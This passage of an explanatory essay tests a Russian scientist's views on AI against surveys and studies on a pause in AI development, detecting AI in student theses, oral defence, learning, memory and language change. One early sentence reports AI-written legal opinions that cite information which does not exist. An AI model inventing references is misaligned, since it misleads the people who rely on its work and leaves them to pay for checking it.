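This is sensible advice about strangers and forged pages, but it helps less with chatbots, because the same well-known service can give a true answer and then a false one. She came closer to that problem in her August 2026 lecture, where, according to NIA Nizhny Novgorod, she said that detecting fakes now takes serious expertise. Her example was legal opinions in which AI refers to information that does not exist. Somebody then has to spend time and money checking them. Unlike a forgery, an invented reference can appear without anyone intending to deceive.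 A lawyer can usually expose it by looking for the original, but a child who receives a convincing video of a parent has no such easy check.

Many Americans share her doubts about people's judgement. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found in a May 2026 poll that 55% of adults were not confident that others would keep their ability to think critically and evaluate information, while 15% were confident. Among users of language models, 22% said they had felt manipulated. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others.

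### Whether a pause could work

Chernigovskaya considers a voluntary halt to AI development "ridiculous", because "there is always someone who will continue working on it". She told Lipich that Elon Musk had written a letter proposing a pause, and that a large share of specialists had refused to sign because they wanted a total ban. A rival company would answer that others were welcome to ban AI for themselves.

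Her account of the letter is only partly right. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published it in March 2023, and Musk was one of more than a thousand signatories, according to T-invariant's *Letter from Billionaires* (2023). The letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time.

Some non-signers did think the letter asked for too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, gave this as his reason in Time magazine. But there is no good evidence that this was the usual reason, and prominent experts objected to the idea of an emergency. ForkLog's *Meta says AI fears are 'premature'* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called debates about existential risk "very premature" when no system could yet learn as well as a cat.

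Her argument does not depend on who signed the 2023 letter. Suppose two companies would both prefer that neither build a dangerous system. Each may still gain by continuing, whether or not the other stops, so both continue. This is a strong objection to one company stopping alone, but a weaker one to the letter, which called for every laboratory to stop and for governments to step in if they did not do so quickly. Chernigovskaya does not consider enforced limits on AI companies, although she recommends limits rather than a ban for children.

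The proposals of 2026 start from her premise and try to bind all the rivals. In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which called on the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the law should require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and the public seems to hold a similar view, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans would slow development but not stop it. Such rules would answer Chernigovskaya's objection for companies within one country, because a rival could no longer simply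 refuse. However, an American law would not bind a developer in China, so her objection still applies to foreign rivals unless governments can agree on limits and check that others keep to them.

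## Effects on student writing, memory and language

Chernigovskaya's most practical advice about ChatGPT concerns student papers. In the RIA Novosti interview of September 2024, she mentioned "a serious discussion" about accepting papers even if GPT had written 40% of them. She objected that somebody would have to measure that share and prove a paper exceeded the limit, or the student could sue. She said specialists admit they cannot prove it. She could tell "from a mile away" when a student she knew had not written something, but she had no formal proof either. She therefore wanted universities to ban papers written with GPT altogether, and the only way she had thought of to catch them was to make students defend their work orally. When she asked her interviewer, Lipich, about being treated by a doctor whose student papers a neural network had written, Lipich did not want such a doctor.

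The argument supports oral defence better than it supports a ban. Under a ban, universities would not have to measure AI's share of the work, but they would still have to prove that a student had used AI, and they could face the same lawsuit. A ban also seems inconsistent with her view that banning the internet for children is useless.

### The 40% proposal and the Russian rules

She did not say who had proposed the 40% limit, and its origin is unclear. It may come from the minimum share of original text that Russian universities commonly require in a thesis, since a 60% minimum leaves 40% for everything else, but this is a guess.

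In early 2023 Alexander Zhadan, a student at the Russian State University for the Humanities in Moscow, announced that ChatGPT had written the thesis he had just graduated with. That August, Moscow City University allowed students to use text and data from chatbots in their theses if they analysed and reworked what they borrowed, according to www1.ru's *AI as a gift for September 1* (2023). HSE University, also in Moscow, launched a competition for the best use of AI in 2024 theses, in which entrants had to describe their tools and say whether they had worked. www1.ru's *All Years of Study in One Prompt* (2025) reports that by August 2025, eleven universities in a project run by the technology company Yandex supported the use of AI in theses. More than 500 students had taken part, using AI mainly to organise text and compile literature reviews.

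Russia still had no common rule in November 2026. The science ministry told RIA Novosti that each university decides for itself how to check theses for borrowed text, and that it was working on regulations for AI. The upper house of parliament had recommended a single approach to the checks. Vesti, the state broadcaster's site, reported that the ministry also said it did not aim to ban AI completely. In August, Vesti reported that Viktor Vaipan, who heads a department of information law at Moscow State University, had told RIA Novosti that he opposed a full ban but wanted students to declare their use of AI.

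The Sochi branch of RUDN University has dropped the thesis for law students who enrolled in 2024 and will graduate in 2028. They will sit state examinations instead, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. Most universities have instead added alternatives to the thesis, such as projects, start-ups, articles and portfolios, the business daily Vedomosti reported in July. Konstantin Mogilevsky, the deputy science minister, told RIA Novosti that there was no plan to abolish written theses but that their defence needed to regain an element of spoken communication. He believes an experienced teacher can tell from a student's first words who wrote the paper. Russian officials have thus come to support Chernigovskaya's remedy of spoken assessment, but not her ban.

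### How often detectors and teachers are wrong

A detector is a program that uses word choice and sentence patterns to estimate how likely it is that a machine wrote a passage. Unlike a plagiarism checker, it can't show an original that the student copied, so its result is always a probability.

Antiplagiat, whose software many Russian universities use, found signs of AI in 36% of the 2.73 million student works it checked between April and June 2026, up from 22% a year earlier. The technology site CNews, which reported the figures, said the share of text that was likely generated had risen from 5.4% to 8%. The figures reflect what the software flagged, so they match actual AI use only if the software makes few mistakes.

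Independent tests of AI detectors have found very different error rates. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 English essays written by people for a language test. On average, the detectors attributed 61% of the essays to a machine, probably because learners use a small, predictable vocabulary. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas (2025) found that the best commercial detector made almost no errors on passages of medium length or longer, while an open-source one wrongly flagged a large share of human writing. Chernigovskaya's experts were right about many detectors in 2024, but "we cannot prove it" is now too strong for a long text copied unedited from a chatbot.

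Even a good AI detector will wrongly flag some students' work if it checks enough papers. Suppose a university receives 10,000 theses, 2,000 of them partly machine-written, and its detector flags 90% of those but also 2% of the theses written without AI. It will flag 1,800 theses correctly and 160 wrongly, so about one in twelve flagged students will be innocent. If only 200 students had used AI, the same detector would flag 180 theses correctly and 196 wrongly, so more than half of the flagged students would be innocent. At Antiplagiat's scale, a 1% error rate on 1.7 million works written without AI would produce 17,000 false flags.

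To enforce the 40% rule, a detector would have to tell 39% from 41% in Russian text that a student has mixed with a chatbot's and then edited, which none of these tests measured. Students can also disguise generated text. In *Simple techniques to bypass GenAI text detectors*, Perkins and colleagues (2024) found that six detectors were right only 39.5% of the time on machine-written samples, and that accuracy fell by a further 17.4 percentage points after simple changes such as added spelling errors. Antiplagiat (2024) leaves it to the department to decide, under the university's rules, whether to admit a thesis. In December 2026 the newspaper Izvestia reported that universities do not treat automated analysis as clear proof of AI use and want to judge a graduate's contribution and understanding instead.

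The evidence on teachers' intuition is also mixed. Peter Scarfe and colleagues (2024) secretly submitted ChatGPT's answers to online examinations at the University of Reading in England, in the names of 33 invented students. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* reports that markers missed 94% of the submissions and on average gave them higher marks than real students received. But people who often use ChatGPT for writing can be much better judges. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, by Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025), reports that a majority vote of five such people misclassified only one of 300 articles. Chernigovskaya was talking about students whose earlier work she knew, which gave her an advantage over both groups that a lecturer with 300 first-year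 students does not have.

### Oral defence and its price

In an oral defence, the examiner can mark what the student knows without having to prove who wrote the paper. Students pass or fail on how well they understand the subject, whether or not they used AI, which is surely the right test for Chernigovskaya's doctor.

Russian students already defend their final theses before a committee, and Zhadan passed his defence with the lowest passing mark. A ten-minute talk with slides is easy to rehearse, so the defence has to include questions the student could not have prepared for, such as why they rejected another method or what would change if one result were wrong.

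Examining 200 students this way, for 25 minutes each with two examiners, would take about 167 hours of staff time, or four working weeks for one person, not counting reports and appeals. Extending the practice from theses to every term paper would take several times as long.

*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2025), by Panos Ipeirotis, describes a cheaper form of oral defence that he and Konstantinos Rizakos tried at New York University. A voice program questioned 36 students about their own projects for an average of 25 minutes each, and language models marked the answers, at a total cost of about 15 dollars. In this one small class, most students agreed that the examination tested what they really understood, but 83% found it more stressful than a written one and only 13% preferred it.

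### Whether students learn less

In her question about the doctor, Chernigovskaya assumes that students who let a program write their papers don't learn what the papers were supposed to teach. There is less evidence on this than the number of publications suggests. A Stanford review, which Education Week described in November 2026 in "Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple", found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

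An experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey illustrates the difference. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of them an ordinary chatbot while they practised mathematics. These students solved 48% more of the practice problems than classmates without AI, but did 17% worse in a later examination without it. Others used a version that withheld the answers and gave hints designed by teachers. They solved even more of the practice problems, and did no worse in the examination than classmates without AI.

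Evidence on doctors themselves is scarcer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the doctors there began using AI to spot growths in the bowel. The share of patients in whom they found a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop. It also concerns experienced doctors using a visual skill, which is quite different from a medical student writing an essay. Still, it suggests that the risk Chernigovskaya had in mind also applies to practising doctors.

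### Information, knowledge and memory

Chernigovskaya told Lipich that information is not knowledge. She described the internet as an unsorted mix of facts and falsehoods, where an explanation of why the Earth is round may appear alongside a report that somebody saw the turtle it stands on. Knowledge, she said, has structure and connects causes with effects, and people need a teacher to explain what the information means. In her view, a smartphone can put the whole internet in a person's pocket but cannot replace schools and universities.

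She was talking about the web, and her point is harder to apply to a chatbot, which does some of what she expects from a teacher when it selects and orders material and explains causes. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues reported that 194 physics students at Harvard learned more than twice as much from an AI tutor as from a good class on the same material, and in less time. But the tutor relied on experienced teachers, who had designed its lessons and supplied worked solutions.

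Information that people have to piece together themselves may even have an advantage over a ready-made summary. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) had people learn about a subject, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, from either a language model's summary or ordinary web links, and then write advice to a friend. *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning* covers seven studies with more than 10,000 participants. Those who read the summaries put less effort into their advice and wrote shorter, more generic texts, even when the underlying facts were the same. Having to combine the information themselves seems to have helped the people who used web links learn. This fits Chernigovskaya's emphasis on structure, though people may need to build some of that structure themselves. Because participants wrote their advice straight afterwards,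 the results provide little evidence about what people remember a year later.

She also said that memory "needs constant training", and recalled the neurophysiologist Natalia Bekhtereva's advice to throw away notebooks and learn every telephone number, name and appointment by heart. She spoke about memory with more alarm in the August 2026 lecture. According to NIA Nizhny Novgorod, she said that when memory lies "in the pocket", its functions shift, and asked why anyone would remember the multiplication table if a device can calculate everything. She repeated an observation by Alexander Auzan, dean of economics at Moscow State University, that strong students can produce a 72-slide presentation but, when asked about a contradiction between the eighth and tenth slides, no longer remember what was on them.

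This anecdote is second-hand, and few people could remember 72 slides they had made themselves. But it does explain why memory should matter even to someone who insists that it is distinct from intelligence, because a person can notice that two claims conflict only while holding both in mind.

The best-known experiment on memory and AI-assisted writing came close to Auzan's test. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people in the Boston area to write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just submitted, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. The obvious explanation is that people remember less of what they did not compose. The ChatGPT users' recordings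 also showed weaker connections between brain regions. The study does not show lasting damage, and only 18 participants returned for the final session, when the groups swapped methods.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a 2026 paper by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, found a similar drawback in programming. In its experiment, 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar tool. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had it write the code. The result may not apply to essay writing, and the quiz immediately followed the task, so it did not test long-term memory.

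Reading inaccurate text can also distort memory, though it may not matter whether AI wrote it. The Russian news site Monavista describes an American experiment in which 331 people watched an animated road accident and read a summary of it the next day. Correct answers fell from 83.6% after an accurate summary to 44.8% after an inaccurate one, whether a person or a program had written it.

### What people would have left to do

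Chernigovskaya's broadest complaint is that neural networks could take over work that people might enjoy. She mentioned a program that had finished Beethoven's Tenth Symphony and Hollywood scriptwriters' fears for their jobs, and asked why anyone needs another Dürer when the real one exists. She then posed what she called an existential question: if networks write the novels, paint the pictures and make the films, "Why don't we leave just a little bit for ourselves to do?!"

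No experiment can settle this concern, which combines two losses: people may stop doing creative work, and they may stop earning a living from it. A program that paints can put painters out of work, but it does not stop anyone from painting, just as chess programs have not stopped people from playing chess. The linguist Maxim Krongauz made the point about livelihoods in June 2026, when he said, according to the regional news site Newslab, that a novelist working with AI would finish sooner than one working alone and might write a better book. People can choose whether to keep painting or writing, though for students the choice is partly their teachers'. Krongauz thinks AI has made the traditional essay pointless as an assignment. Chernigovskaya would have students write half a page in the style of Lermontov or Karamzin. A chatbot can now do this in seconds, so students would have to write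 it in class.

### Messaging, chatbots and style

The Karamzin exercise was Chernigovskaya's response to the language of text messages. When Lipich asked about missing commas and abbreviations such as "plz", she said that messaging is speech written down, and that leaving out punctuation saves time and is fashionable. She recalled the linguist Tatiana Nikolaeva's prediction that language would speed up and convey more information per unit of time. Her teacher, Lyudmila Verbitskaya, used to regret that the middle style had replaced the high one and the low style had replaced the middle. Chernigovskaya shares that regret ("I am a conservative. I want high style"), but she also said that language always changes and that an educated person should master several styles, including swearing.

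None of this is about AI, so quoting it as her verdict on ChatGPT would be a mistake. Chatbots normally write complete, correctly punctuated sentences. If they influence how people write, people will probably use fewer abbreviations like "plz".

Krongauz, a professor at HSE University and the Russian State University for the Humanities, fears the influence of AI. In September 2026 he argued that people adapt to whomever they talk to most, so those who talk mainly to AI may lose irony, subtext and hidden humour and become "more direct, stricter and clearer", RIA Novosti reports. His example was the Russian for "well done", which can be sincere praise or the opposite. He conceded that AI can joke on request and may learn indirectness in time, according to RT's Russian service. But in June he attributed young people's shrinking vocabulary to reading less fiction.

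In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Hiromu Yakura and colleagues analysed some 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes, and found that words ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT had edited. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), Bryce Anderson, Riley Galpin and Tom Juzek reduced this problem by studying 22 million words of unscripted talk from science and technology podcasts. They found a moderate rise in AI-associated words but no consistent change in their synonyms. However, some of these words were already spreading before 2022, and technology podcast hosts are probably among the heaviest users of chatbots.

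AI suggestions can also make people's writing more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues had 118 people in India and the United States write about subjects such as food and festivals. When the Indian participants used automatic suggestions, their writing became more like the Americans'. This finding is closer to Krongauz's worry than a count of "delve", but all three studies concern English, and none measured irony. Testing his prediction would require recording how Russian speakers talk to one another without a chatbot over several years.
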